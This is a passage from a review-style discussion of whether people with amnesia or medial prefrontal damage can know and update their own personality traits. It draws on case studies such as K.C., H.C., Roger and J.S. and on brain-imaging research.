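Like K.R.'s family, the caregivers may have idealised the past out of nostalgia, and a patient who flattered himself would then agree with his caregiver. Researchers could test this by comparing each patient's self-ratings with the other six caregivers' memories of their own relatives, which would give 42 mismatched pairs. If these pairs agreed nearly as well as the real ones, the patients' apparent knowledge of their former selves would mostly be a description of a likeable, typical person. Klein and his co-workers used the same idea when they compared D.B.'s ratings with those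 of other families.

Seven patients is a large sample for such a rare condition, but it still gives statistical tests little power. A simple sign test counts how many patients' self-ratings match the past better than the present, and all seven would have to do so for the result to be significant (2 × 0.5⁷ = .016). If only six did, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance would be .125. Tests that use the size of the differences can detect more, but one or two patients with very large changes can sway the result. A group result also leaves open whether one of the seven, like K.C., had noticed that he had changed.

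### When the questionnaire measures the injury

Some items on personality questionnaires ask about things that amnesia directly prevents. *The associations between personality traits and quality of life, satisfaction with life* raises this problem for people with dementia. The study's short questionnaire measured conscientiousness partly by asking people whether they often forget to put things back in their proper place. A person with memory loss will forget more often, however conscientious they are.

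The Big Five Inventory has similar items, including one about whether a person makes plans and follows through with them. A woman who always kept her promises might still mean to keep them but now forget them within minutes. If a psychologist asked whether she follows through with her plans, she would say yes. Her husband, who has watched her abandon one plan after another, would say no, although he would have said yes before her illness.

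She could have based her outdated answer on her intentions rather than on an outdated description of herself, because her behaviour has changed but her intentions have not. So introspective computation can also produce answers that match the past, at least for traits where the injury keeps a person from acting as she intends.

Some of the changes that relatives notice after hippocampal damage seem to be of this kind. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, close relatives who had known the patients for an average of 32 years rated five of them on a questionnaire covering 28 characteristics. The patients had changed most in how easily they were overwhelmed, followed by how dependent they were. The average change for "easily overwhelmed" was 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the patients differed a lot.

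A patient may well be unaware of either change. He may need help twenty times a day and remember none of those occasions. He may become overwhelmed in a crowded shop but feel calm in a quiet room with a psychologist. By contrast, a man who has become quiet can notice it while he answers the question.

Garland and colleagues' explanation therefore needs support from items that amnesia doesn't directly affect. The Big Five Inventory has some, such as whether a person tends to be quiet. If the patients' answers on those items were also out of date, a self-image that has stopped updating would be the better explanation. If they were out of date only on items about planning, reliability and coping, the patients might have been reporting their intentions.

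### Damage outside the hippocampus

Diseases that destroy the medial temporal lobes on both sides usually damage other regions too. Roger's infection also damaged his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and orbitofrontal cortex, which researchers have linked to emotion, social behaviour and self-awareness. A patient with damage like his might fail to notice a change in himself for reasons other than memory. People with frontotemporal dementia can fail to notice such changes even though their memory is usually fairly good early in the disease.

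Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition, shows how hard the two causes are to separate. In *Personality traits and personality problems in Korsakoff syndrome patients*, observers reported that patients had become more rigid and socially avoidant over the years, while the patients described themselves as healthy. In this they resemble Garland's patients, but the observers also reported that the patients had been emotional, unpredictable and fearful in the past. A patient who accurately described his former self would have mentioned some of those problems. These patients seem to have had too favourable a view of themselves both in the past and at the time of the study, which a failure to update their self-image cannot explain. The researchers attributed it to a lack of self-awareness.

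Ideally, a study separating memory from judgment would use patients whose damage is confined to the hippocampus and the tissue next to it, but there are very few of them. It is more practical to compare people with similar frontal damage who differ in how well they can learn. If those with severe amnesia had much more outdated views of themselves, it would be reasonable to attribute this to their memory loss.

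### Why K.C. might have been different

K.C. also had severe amnesia after medial temporal damage, but he seems to have described his new, reserved personality rather than his earlier thrill-seeking one. The table compares him with the patients who apparently did not update their self-ratings.

| | K.C. | K.R. | The seven patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides; parts of the thalamus and frontal lobes | Widespread, from Alzheimer's disease | Medial temporal lobes |
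| Ability to learn facts | Very limited; needed many repetitions | Learned almost nothing about her caregiver in two and a half years | Severe anterograde amnesia |
| Time of testing | More than ten years after the accident | Within about three years of diagnosis | Repeatedly over one year |
| Change in personality | From thrill-seeking and outgoing to reserved | Dramatic, according to her family | Enough to alter the caregivers' ratings |
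| People who could tell them about it | Parents and siblings, whom he saw constantly | Her daughter, and staff who had not known her before | Caregivers |
| Test | Trait adjectives; percentage agreement | Trait adjectives; correlations | Big Five Inventory; differences from caregivers' ratings |
| Description that fitted better | His mother's, of the present | Her family's, of the past | Caregivers', of the past |

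The size of K.C.'s injury does not obviously explain why he could learn about himself. Davidson and colleagues report that he lost almost all of his hippocampus, septal area and posterior thalamus on both sides, so it would be surprising if he could learn because his memory system was in better condition than the other patients'. A few patches of his hippocampal tissue did survive, and researchers still disagree about how much factual learning is possible in severe amnesia, so a small advantage can't be ruled out.

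Time is a more plausible explanation, at least for the difference between K.C. and K.R. K.C. had more than a decade of daily exposure to his new personality, while K.R.'s was still changing when she was tested. Someone who learns slowly needs their personality to stay the same long enough to learn it, and K.R.'s progressive disease prevented that. The injuries of Garland's patients were not progressive, so time explains their outdated self-ratings only if they had lived with their new personalities for much less time than K.C. or learned even more slowly than he did.

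K.C.'s family may also have made the difference. But the other patients had relatives or caregivers too, so K.C.'s family would have had to comment more often, or on different things. This is plausible, because it is easier to tell a man that he has become quiet than that he has become irritable or helpless. Families may keep unwelcome observations to themselves, so a patient would learn mainly about changes that are pleasant or harmless to mention.

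Alternatively, K.C.'s inclinations may have changed while those of the other patients mostly had not. He no longer wanted to take risks, judging by his behaviour in the gambling experiments, and he was not much inclined to talk. He could have noticed both without learning anything. If Garland's patients had changed mainly by becoming forgetful, dependent and easily overwhelmed, introspection would have led them to the same answers as before their injuries. This would reconcile the cases without supposing that K.C. could learn something the others could not. This explanation is less convincing for K.R., who described her daughter's personality well and must have used stored knowledge to do so.

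The results may also conflict because the evidence about K.C. is weak. His agreement with his mother may have been little better than chance, whereas Garland's finding comes from seven people who all completed a standard questionnaire several times. K.C.'s result therefore most needs to be repeated. For now, the better-supported conclusion is that severe anterograde amnesia often leaves people with an outdated view of at least some of their traits. It is too early to say that this always happens, or that K.C.'s case proves it doesn't have to.

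### A study that could separate the explanations

The most useful improvement would be to measure personality before the injury, so that nobody has to remember what the patient used to be like. Large studies of ageing already do something similar. *How do people change before and during dementia?* uses data from 22,611 older Americans, 5,507 of them with cognitive impairment, who rated their own personalities every four years between 2006 and 2020. Because they rated themselves at the time, nostalgia or a caregiver's distress could not distort the earlier ratings.

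Self-ratings alone, however, would not show whether someone had updated his view of his own personality. If his ratings stayed the same after he became ill, his personality might have stayed the same, or it might have changed without his knowing. Researchers would also need a friend or relative to rate him before and after the illness, so that they could see whose description had changed.

Researchers would need to test the patient soon after his personality changed, as Juskenaite and colleagues proposed, test him again years later, and compare different kinds of traits, because the explanations predict different results.

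| Explanation | Self-ratings within weeks of the change | Self-ratings ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's summary of himself no longer updates | Old personality | Old personality |
| He slowly learns from his own behaviour | Old personality | New personality, especially for traits he shows every day |
| His family tells him | Old personality | New personality for traits they discuss, including any they are wrong about |
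| He notices how he is inclined to act | New personality where his inclinations have changed | The same pattern as before |
| He misjudges how his behaviour looks to others | Wrong mainly about traits that depend on other people's reactions | The same pattern as before |

Researchers could test the family explanation more easily by giving a patient feedback themselves. For example, they could show him each day that he had spoken much less than others in a recorded conversation, without commenting on his personality. After several months, they would ask him whether he was talkative. If he had begun to call himself quiet, and a similar patient without the feedback had not, this would show that repeated feedback can change a person's self-image even when they remember none of it.

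The trait would have to be one that the patient could not notice in himself during the test, so "quiet" is a poor choice for anyone who is obviously silent in the interview. Punctuality would be better, because a man could notice that he intends to be on time without learning that he is usually late.

Patients with the opposite memory problem could also help test Garland and colleagues' explanation. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, studied S.G., whose amnesia after a lack of oxygen mainly affected his memory of the past. He was less certain about his traits than the comparison participants were, perhaps because people normally draw confidence from what they remember or know of their past, although a person can be uncertain and still give accurate answers. Garland and colleagues' explanation predicts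 that if someone like S.G. changed, he would update his self-image because he could still form new memories, even though he had lost much of his memory of the past on which he first built it.

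## Lifelong amnesia and the category of personal semantic memory

Someone who loses his memory as an adult has already had years to form an opinion of himself. D.B. had 78 years of apparently normal memory and K.C. had 30. Their cases suggest that people can judge their traits without recalling events, but not that people could learn their traits without ever being able to recall events. R.J., the autistic man whose difficulties went back to infancy, comes closer to showing that such learning is possible, but his autism and low IQ make his answers hard to interpret.

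People with developmental amnesia provide a cleaner test. Damage to the hippocampus very early in life leaves them with poor memory for events, yet they can learn many facts. *When the extended hippocampal system is of no need for context-free memory* describes one such patient whose factual memory was normal or better. Such a person can apparently learn that Paris is the capital of France without ever being able to recall the lesson, and might learn about his own character in the same way.

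### Two patients who grew up with hippocampal damage

*Functional independence within the self-memory system* (Picard, Mayor-Dubois and colleagues, 2013) describes two patients, whom it calls Valentine and Jocelyn, with brain injuries from around the time of birth. Both had a severely shrunken hippocampus on each side of the brain and very poor memory for events. Valentine had normal knowledge of the world and of autobiographical facts. Jocelyn, whose damage extended to the neighbouring cortex, was impaired in both.

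The patients completed the Tennessee Self-Concept Scale, a questionnaire about how people see themselves, and their mothers checked the answers. Both patients scored mostly within the normal range, although they saw themselves more favourably than healthy people did. The researchers concluded that people may be able to form a self-concept without episodic memories.

Jocelyn's result is more surprising because it suggests that someone can have trouble learning the facts of their own life and still develop an ordinary view of their own personality. But a score in the normal range shows only that the answers were not unusual. A fond mother might also agree with a flattering answer, which is a real concern here because the scores were favourable.

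In healthy children, self-knowledge and memory for events seem to develop together. *The self‐memory system* reports that between the ages of 3 and 11, children's ability to express knowledge about themselves and their past is closely related to their ability to keep track of who did what. This is consistent with the findings from Valentine and Jocelyn. Remembering events may help a child learn what she is like even if she could learn it in other ways, and both abilities may improve partly because her language does.

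### H.C.'s past, present and future selves

In *Temporal Self-Appraisal in Developmental Amnesia*, Halilova (2019) tested H.C., a 30-year-old woman who was born prematurely and probably had trouble breathing soon after birth. H.C. had finished high school, completed two years of college and held several jobs. Her hippocampus was about 30% smaller than normal on each side, and she had no mammillary bodies, which are part of the same memory system. Her factual memory was relatively good, although other researchers had reported some abnormalities in it.

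H.C. rated herself on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire as she was then, as she had been five years earlier and as she expected to be in five years. Halilova added up the differences across the five traits to measure how much H.C. thought she had changed and how much she expected to change. Six months later H.C. repeated the ratings online. A different group of healthy people provided the comparison each time.

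| | Reported change, past five years | Expected change, next five years |
|---|---|---|
| H.C., first test | 17 | 4 |
| 24 healthy people (average) | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| H.C., six months later | 14 | 4 |
| 100 healthy people (average) | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Healthy people usually say that they have changed more in the past than they expect to change in the future, which psychologists call the end of history illusion. One explanation is that people find it harder to imagine the future than to remember the past, and mistake this difficulty for a lack of change. If so, H.C. should have shown the opposite pattern, because she said that she was better at imagining the future than at remembering the past, but she showed the usual illusion. An earlier study had found that her ability to imagine the future was impaired, and Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011) disagreed in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia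 can construct future scenarios*, but the prediction requires only that she imagines the future better than she remembers the past.

Halilova concluded that people don't need episodic memory to compare themselves with their past and future selves. She found no significant difference between H.C. and the healthy people, but this is weak evidence because the test could have missed a very large difference. In the first experiment, the healthy people's reported change exceeded their expected change by an average of 4 points. Halilova's statistics imply that this gap had a standard deviation of about 6.5, so H.C.'s gap would have differed significantly only if it was above roughly 18 or below −10. H.C. would still have counted as normal if she had expected to change 9 points more than she reported having changed, a strong reversal of the illusion.

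It also doesn't prove much that her gap was in the usual direction. In the second experiment, the average gap was 1.8 points and the standard deviation was about 5.5, so if the gaps were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of healthy people would not have shown the illusion.

The stability of H.C.'s answers is more informative. Over six months, her personality ratings correlated at .81. She also rated qualities such as her popularity and loneliness in elementary school, in high school, at present, and in five and ten years, and these ratings correlated at .97. Her ratings of her school years were stable too, but correlated only weakly to moderately with her ratings of the present. So she wasn't just describing her present self with small adjustments.

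Introspective computation cannot easily explain this, because H.C. could not work out from her inclinations today how popular she was at school. She probably had some stored knowledge of those years, perhaps a generalisation or something her family had told her. Or she could have relied on a general belief about what teenagers are like, which would also produce stable answers.

Halilova did not ask anyone who knew H.C. to rate her, so H.C. may have been consistently wrong about herself. H.C. also had unusually high self-esteem, scoring 28 out of 30 on a standard questionnaire. In the first experiment, she reported significantly more social improvement since high school than the healthy people did. The difference was no longer significant when Halilova compared her with 36 people chosen for their high self-esteem, but they averaged only about 24, so they were not a close match.

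H.C. may also have had more event memory than K.C., who had lost far more of his hippocampus. A brain injured at birth may also organise memory differently from one injured in adulthood. So it is risky to conclude from her case that ordinary people learn their traits without using memories of events. The evidence from her and from Picard's patients supports the more modest claim that someone can form a stable view of their own personality despite lifelong, very poor event memory.

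### Four kinds of knowledge about oneself

H.C.'s knowledge of her school self would count as personal semantic memory, which *Personal semantics* (Renoult, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) divides into four kinds.

Autobiographical facts are details of a person's life, such as the town where she was born. Self-knowledge covers identity and traits, such as stubbornness. Repeated events are things a person has done many times and can describe without recalling any particular occasion, such as walking to school with her brother. Autobiographically significant concepts are general knowledge closely linked to a person's own memories. For example, many people know who David Bowie was, but his name also reminds some of them of a concert they went to.

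Patients with amnesia who cannot recall single events often cannot recall repeated ones either, but they usually keep more of their knowledge of personal facts. Amnesia can also affect some of these facts more than others. Halilova describes a 2016 study by Matthew Grilli and Mieke Verfaellie in which people with medial temporal damage had trouble producing facts that included some detail of time or place, such as "my first child was born during a blizzard". Those whose damage was confined to the medial temporal lobe had no trouble with facts without such detail, such as "I have four siblings".

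Grilli and Verfaellie (2014) concluded in *Personal semantic memory*, an earlier review of research on amnesia, that there is more than one kind of personal semantic memory. They argued that people need the medial temporal lobe to retrieve autobiographical facts, though less than they need it to recall events, and do not need it to recall their traits and roles.

They also thought that people could learn new traits and roles without it. That is now harder to believe, because the seven patients in *Who Are You?* gave self-ratings that seemed out of date. Retrieving an old opinion of oneself and forming a new one may well depend on different parts of the brain.

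The four kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. *The shared and unique neural correlates of personal semantic, general semantic*, a brain-imaging study, gives "I am adept at yoga" as an example of an autobiographical fact. Tanguay, Johnen and colleagues (2021), in *The ERP correlates of self-knowledge in ageing*, give "I am a fast reader" as an example of self-knowledge. These statements seem to be the same kind, so a finding about "autobiographical facts" in one study may partly concern what another study calls traits.

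### What patients say when nobody supplies the words

Most of the patients described so far only had to accept or reject adjectives. Grilli and Verfaellie (2015), in *Supporting the self-concept with memory*, asked eight people with medial temporal amnesia and 12 healthy people to complete eight statements beginning "I am". The participants then explained in their own words why each of their four highest-ranked statements described them, and finally tried to recall six specific events for each.

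Both groups explained their statements mainly by drawing on personal semantic memory, especially autobiographical facts. Even healthy people, who could remember plenty of events, mostly gave facts. This fits the summary model fairly well, although people may justify a description with different information from what they used to arrive at it.

The people with amnesia produced fewer of these facts than the healthy people, and the difference was larger for traits than for roles. According to Halilova, they were also less likely to include traits among their top four statements. Unlike the people with amnesia, the healthy people mostly recalled unique events in the final task.

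The shortfall may arise because roles come with facts that are easy to state. A woman who says she is a mother can name her children, but if she says she is generous, she has to think of generous things she does, and she may have little to add even if she is right. Another explanation is that people with amnesia say less whenever a task is open-ended, perhaps because they lose track of what they have already said. This seems less likely, because it would affect roles as much as traits.

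H.C. had a similar difficulty. When researchers asked her to describe herself in a paragraph, she gave only general characteristics such as "friendly" and "loyal". Healthy people often added when or where a trait applied, for instance by calling themselves introverted "especially in new situations". Halilova treats this as preliminary evidence, because it comes from unpublished data on one patient. But Klein's scope hypothesis would predict this result, because H.C. cannot recall the events that would show her where a generalisation stops applying.

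### A mother who could not remember her second child's birth

Rathbone, Moulin and Conway (2009), in *Autobiographical memory and amnesia*, describe PJM, an academic who had a serious bicycle accident at 35. She was in a coma for several weeks, and afterwards could not remember the roughly 18 months before the accident. During those months she had decided to have a second child, given birth and moved house.

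PJM had trouble with older events too. Given 20 common nouns as cues, she could not think of any memory for seven. The researchers classed only three of the 13 memories she produced as memories of specific events. When given the word "restaurant", she replied that she remembered lots of restaurants but could not think of one particular memory.

Rathbone and her co-workers then asked PJM to complete four "I am" statements. She wrote that she was a mum, active, academic and the survivor of an accident. They asked for eight memories connected with each statement, and she managed 15 of the 32. She said that even these were mostly not memories of events: "I have those *facts* I can tell you, not 'memories'".

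The researchers concluded that she had a coherent sense of herself over time, and that conceptual knowledge can support people's identity when they cannot recall the events behind that knowledge. Her case shows this well for roles. She could not remember her second child's birth, but she lived with the child and had no reason to doubt that she was a mother.

It is much weaker evidence about traits. Only "active" is clearly a trait, and the researchers did not test whether PJM's descriptions of her personality were accurate. She had updated her view of herself in one respect since the injury, by adding "survivor of an accident", but other people would certainly have told her about the accident.

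PJM also kept many more memories than K.C. or D.B. She could recall specific events from the months before her interview, and her amnesia for the time before the accident covered a small part of her life. It is therefore unclear how much of her sense of identity rested on facts alone.

### Recording the brain during judgments about oneself

If knowing one's own traits differs from knowing other facts, the brain might respond differently when people use each kind of knowledge. Tanguay and colleagues placed electrodes on the scalps of 28 young and 26 older adults. The participants judged whether trait words described themselves in the present, past or future, and whether they described certain groups of people. They then tried to recognise the words they had seen.

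The researchers measured two waves in the electrical signal. The N400, which appears about 400 milliseconds after a word, is related to processing its meaning. The late positive component comes later and is usually larger when people recollect something. In the young adults, this later wave was largest in the recognition test, smallest for judgments about groups and in between for judgments about themselves. In earlier studies of young adults, members of the same team had found that the late positive component was larger when people thought about their past or future traits than when they thought about their present ones.

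This suggests that healthy young people may use something like event memory to think about what they used to be like. H.C.'s stable ratings of her school years suggest that a person can think about their past self with little event memory. In the older adults, the later wave did not clearly differ between the three kinds of memory, although it differed more in those who scored higher on tests of episodic memory.

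The results don't show that trait knowledge is stored separately. The late positive component can also grow when a word is emotionally significant, and people care more about whether they are selfish than about whether some group is. The self also differs from a group in being a single person, so the participant's mother would be a better comparison. The young adults' recordings came from one of the earlier studies, so they don't independently confirm its findings.

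In the brain-imaging study with the yoga example, 48 people judged whether statements about general facts, autobiographical facts, repeated events and unique events were true. All four kinds of statement activated much the same network, and activity increased in that order, from general facts to unique events.

The researchers tested two descriptions of this pattern. In the first, a continuum, activity rises in equal steps from general facts to unique events (coded −3, −1, 1 and 3). In the second, activity differs only between facts and events, so the two kinds of fact match each other, as do the two kinds of event (coded −1, −1, 1 and 1). Both patterns were statistically significant and accounted for almost equal shares of the effect (49% and 51%).

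That is not surprising, because the two predictions are nearly the same. The correlation between them is

(3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / (√20 × √4) = 0.89

The results support a shared network, but they provide little reason to prefer a continuum to a division between facts and events, because brain activity that fits one will usually fit the other quite well. The study also had no separate condition for personality traits.

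### Ordinary facts, a continuum or a separate category

The simplest view is that "I am stubborn" is an ordinary fact about oneself. Grilli and Verfaellie found that patients can retrieve knowledge of their traits without the medial temporal lobe. This fits the view, because people can also retrieve much long-established general knowledge without it.

The cases of D.B. and Jocelyn are the main difficulty for this view, because both had trouble with facts but apparently not with describing themselves. *Sameness and the self* argues from D.B.'s case that knowledge of one's own traits can be intact when other semantic knowledge, including knowledge of other facts about oneself, is impaired. But D.B. and Jocelyn may have known their own traits better than other facts only because they had thought about them more often. Jocelyn's results could also reflect the difference between answering a questionnaire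 and recalling facts unaided. Ratings of a relative, like D.B.'s ratings of his daughter, would help to rule this out.

On the continuum view, memories range from those with no personal context to those that a person can relive in detail. This explains why amnesia affects memories such as "my first child was born during a blizzard" more than those such as "I have four siblings". The view also allows for gradual change, as when a person slowly forgets a lesson but still knows a fact they learned in it.

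But knowledge of one's own traits is hard to place on a single line. The recordings from young adults suggest that it lies somewhere between general facts and unique events. If so, an injury that spread from the events end would damage it before reaching general facts. D.B.'s injury affected both events and general facts but apparently spared his knowledge of his traits. So memories must differ in at least one way besides how much context they contain, and an obvious candidate is how closely they concern oneself.

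The imaging researchers favour an account of this kind, in which all these memories use the same basic processes, such as visual imagery, spatial detail and self-reflection, but in different proportions. Judging whether one is stubborn, for example, might involve a lot of self-reflection and very little imagery. Traits would then have no separate store, and "personal semantic memory" would be a convenient name for several mixtures of these processes.

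Overlapping brain activity is weak support for this, because one kind of memory may help a person use another. *Reinstatement of personal semantics during episodic recollection* (Sanders, Thakral and Schacter, 2025) describes the hypothesis that conceptual knowledge provides a framework for recollecting events. A man remembering his wedding also knows whom he married, so a brain scan would show activity related to both the event and the fact, even if the brain stored them separately.

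The shared-process account is also so flexible that it could explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers need to predict what will happen when one of the processes fails. If judging one's own traits depends heavily on self-reflection, people who lose that ability should judge their traits badly even if they still remember the events and facts of their lives. The imaging researchers link self-reflection to the medial prefrontal cortex, so damage there should have this effect.

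## Trait judgment after damage to the medial prefrontal cortex

If people need the medial prefrontal cortex to judge their own traits, people with damage there should judge their traits badly even if they still remember their lives. Researchers have tested this in two patients with similar damage. Roger, the patient whose brain infection also destroyed his hippocampus, described himself in nearly the same way a year later. J.S., however, described himself differently from one session to the next, although he could describe someone else normally.

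### What brain scans of healthy people show

Interest in this region comes mainly from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In the usual experiment, participants in a scanner see trait words such as "polite" and "daring" and judge whether each word describes them or, on other trials, another person. Researchers subtract the activity in one task from the activity in the other to remove what the tasks share, such as reading the word, understanding it and pressing a button. *Finding the Self?*, by Kelley, Macrae and colleagues, reported an early experiment of this kind in 2002, and several dozen had followed by the time D'Argembeau published a review, *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing*, in 2013.

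D'Argembeau describes two analyses that pooled the results of many such studies. The medial prefrontal cortex was the region most consistently active when people judged their own traits. Its lower part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responded more to judgments about oneself, and its upper part responded more to judgments about others. In one study that compared judgments about oneself and a best friend, the difference in response was smaller in people who thought they resembled the friend.

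The subtraction doesn't isolate the process of working out the answer, because the two tasks differ in other ways. The woman probably cares more about whether she is honest than about whether a politician is. Her heart might also beat faster when she considers her own honesty, but that wouldn't show that she uses her heart to judge it.

### Knowledge, importance or inclination

The simplest interpretation is that the medial prefrontal cortex helps people retrieve what they know about themselves. According to D'Argembeau, it is the only region consistently active when people think about their traits, recall events from their lives and recall facts about themselves.

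Retrieving knowledge about oneself does not explain two findings about the medial prefrontal cortex. People know a lot about what they were like five years ago, yet the lower part of the region was less active when participants judged their past selves than when they judged their present selves, and about as active as when they judged another person. In another experiment, people sorted pictures of objects into a basket marked "mine" and a basket with someone else's name on it. The region responded more to the objects they had to imagine owning, even though they had only just been told which ones were theirs.

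D'Argembeau prefers what he calls the valuation hypothesis, which holds that the lower part of the region represents how much something matters to a person. Activity there also follows how much people value money, food and other rewards. To test the hypothesis, he and his co-workers scanned people while they judged their own traits. The participants then rated how certain they were about each trait and how important it was to them. Activity rose with importance in the lower part and with certainty in an upper part.

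*The Self-Concept Is Represented in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* reports two experiments that partly support this. The pattern of activity across the region was related to how important a trait was to someone's identity, but not to how well it described them. In the second experiment, the researchers found no such relationship when participants judged their best friend. However, the overall level of activity did not rise with importance, whereas it had in D'Argembeau's work, and the areas identified in the two experiments overlapped little. Importance seems to affect activity in this region, but researchers do not yet agree on where or how.

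A third interpretation is that the region registers how a person is inclined to act, which would make it useful for introspective computation. In another experiment D'Argembeau reviews, people predicted how much they would enjoy activities such as an afternoon in a modern art museum. The lower part of the region was more active when they imagined doing the activity now than when they imagined doing it a year later. This could also explain the weaker response to past selves, because a person can notice what she feels like doing today but not what she felt like doing five years ago.

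Importance and inclination are hard to separate because people often have strong inclinations related to the traits they care about. A better test would use traits for which the two differ. Someone who always feels like staying in bed but doesn't care about punctuality should show a strong response to "punctual" if the region registers inclinations and a weak one if it registers importance.

The three interpretations also predict different effects of damage. If the region retrieves self-knowledge, damage should make self-ratings unreliable. If it registers inclinations, damage should leave a person dependent on stored descriptions of himself, which might be out of date. If it registers importance, a person with damage might know that he is honest but not care. However, D'Argembeau suggests that people need a sense of importance to build and stabilise their view of themselves, so the valuation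 hypothesis could be consistent with unreliable ratings too.

### Roger's answers a year apart

*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, which refers to Roger as patient R, describes his brain damage. The infection destroyed his medial prefrontal cortex on the right and part of it on the left. He also lost about 99% of the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex and 90% of the insula. Tissue at the top and bottom of the left medial prefrontal cortex looked healthy on one type of scan, but other scans showed that it was abnormal too. The researchers thought it might not be working at all.

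About three decades after his illness, Roger's ratings on the Big Five Inventory had a retest reliability of .75 over a year, compared with .71 for 53 healthy people. If his figure is an ordinary correlation and the 44 items are independent, its 95% interval is roughly .58 to .86. He could have been somewhat less consistent than healthy people, but his answers were far from random.

Roger rated himself average in agreeableness and conscientiousness, while his mother and sister rated him high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness. He called himself introverted, but they and researchers who had known him for two decades considered him more extraverted. Self-flattery doesn't explain why he described himself as less agreeable and less outgoing than others did. His relatives' higher rating of his agreeableness is also the opposite of what we would expect if exhaustion had made them underrate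 his good qualities.

According to his family, Roger was reserved before his illness and outgoing afterwards. The researchers therefore suggested that he was describing his old personality, and attributed this to his amnesia. This would make him similar to the seven patients in *Who Are You?*, although his relatives described his earlier personality only informally and did not rate it on the questionnaire.

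Roger's mistake about his extraversion is also hard to explain if people judge their traits by introspective computation. An outgoing man should be able to notice that he feels like talking, and Roger told the experimenter jokes and stories during another part of the study. But if people need the medial prefrontal cortex to sense their inclinations, his injury could have forced him to rely on an old description of himself, which would explain why his answers were both stable and out of date.

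He had noticed or learned some things about himself since the illness. When asked what it was like to be him, he said he was a "normal person with a bad memory". But he insisted that he could still smell, although he had lost his sense of smell completely. He couldn't smell a lemon while blindfolded, but said he could when the experimenter removed the blindfold.

The researchers concluded that most aspects of self-awareness do not require the medial prefrontal cortex. Citing Roger's case, D'Argembeau also suggested that the region may not help people form ideas about themselves. That is reasonable if the claim is only that Roger had a stable self-image, but stable answers are not necessarily correct, and some of his were apparently wrong.

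### J.S., who could describe someone else

*Impaired personal trait knowledge, but spared other-person trait knowledge* (Marquine, Grilli and colleagues, 2016) describes J.S. An aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, had damaged his medial prefrontal cortex on both sides. *Who am I really?* (Stendardi, Giacometti Giordani and colleagues, 2023) describes the damage as mostly on the right, as in Roger's case.

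J.S. answered questions such as "are you an introvert?" in two sessions. His answers about himself were less consistent and less accurate than those of healthy people, but he judged another person's traits as consistently and accurately as they did, so he understood the words and could use the rating scale. He also favoured flattering traits to a normal degree, for himself and for the other person, so a normal preference for such traits does not show that someone knows his own personality.

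J.S.'s inconsistency is more revealing than his inaccuracy. K.R. also rated herself inaccurately, but she gave nearly the same answers each time, as expected if she was relying on an old description of herself. J.S.'s answers varied, so an outdated self-image cannot fully explain them. This variation may also account for some of his inaccuracy, because ratings that keep changing cannot agree closely with any fixed standard.

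A less obvious explanation is that J.S.'s behaviour had become changeable. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe reports from the 1970s of patients who became apathetic, irritable and disinhibited after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex. A man who is irritable one week and apathetic the next might give different but accurate descriptions of himself. Researchers could check this by asking someone close to the patient to rate him at both sessions. If that person's ratings stayed the same while the patient's changed, the problem would probably be in his self-knowledge.

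### Six patients and a hundred activities

Stendardi and colleagues looked for the same problem in six people with damage to the lower medial prefrontal cortex after a burst aneurysm. They compared these patients with eight people who had brain damage elsewhere and 29 healthy people.

The participants considered 100 activities, such as reading a novel or walking to work, instead of personality traits. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to do each one, then did the same for a friend they had never lived with. They repeated the task about a week later. The table shows the average change in a rating between sessions and the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability on which 1 is perfect.

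| Group | Change, self | Change, friend | Reliability, self | Reliability, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.64 | 0.86 | .87 | .79 |
| Damage elsewhere | 0.94 | 1.28 | .75 | .63 |
| Medial prefrontal damage | 1.50 | 1.33 | .48 | .52 |

Both comparison groups rated themselves more consistently than they rated their friends, but the patients with prefrontal damage did not. The patients' ratings of themselves changed significantly more than those of either comparison group. In rating their friends, they were less consistent than healthy people but about as consistent as the people with damage elsewhere.

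Stendardi and colleagues call this a selective loss of self-knowledge. This fairly describes the comparison with the other brain-damaged patients, but the prefrontal patients were not significantly worse at judging themselves than at judging their friends. They had clearly lost the usual advantage for judgments about oneself. J.S.'s deficit seems to have been more selective, since his judgments of another person were normal.

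The patients also couldn't tell which of their self-ratings would last. In healthy people, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 0.41 points less change in the self-rating a week later. In the patients with prefrontal damage, the reduction was only 0.07 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. When the patients rated their friends, greater confidence did predict more stable ratings.

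Memory of earlier answers is unlikely to explain the whole result. The healthy participants may have remembered their earlier answers about themselves better than those about their friends. People usually remember information about themselves better, and *Medial PFC Damage Abolishes the Self-reference Effect* (2012) found that damage to the medial prefrontal cortex removes this advantage. But K.R. and D.B. forgot things within moments and still rated their own traits fairly consistently. Leaving out the one prefrontal patient who did badly on a memory test also made little difference to the result.

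The choice of activities creates a more serious difficulty. D'Argembeau notes that damage to the lower part of the region disturbs people's sense of how much things are worth to them. If a patient's preferences change, he may want a croissant one week and not the next, and rate himself accordingly. His answers would then be inconsistent because his preferences had changed, not because he had lost knowledge of himself. A record of what patients did between the sessions would help distinguish these explanations.

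### Why Roger differed from the others

Surviving tissue on the left might explain why Roger's answers were stable. The apparently spared part included the lowest portion of the region, which responds most strongly to judgments about oneself in healthy people, but his scans suggest that this tissue was not working normally. J.S.'s damage was also mostly on the right, so he may have had spared tissue on the left too. Schneider and Koenigs point out that researchers define the borders of the lower medial prefrontal cortex differently and that damage varies between patients, so two people with "medial prefrontal damage" may have lost different tissue. The researchers scanned Roger while he tapped his fingers. Scanning him while he judged his own traits would better test whether the remaining tissue contributes.

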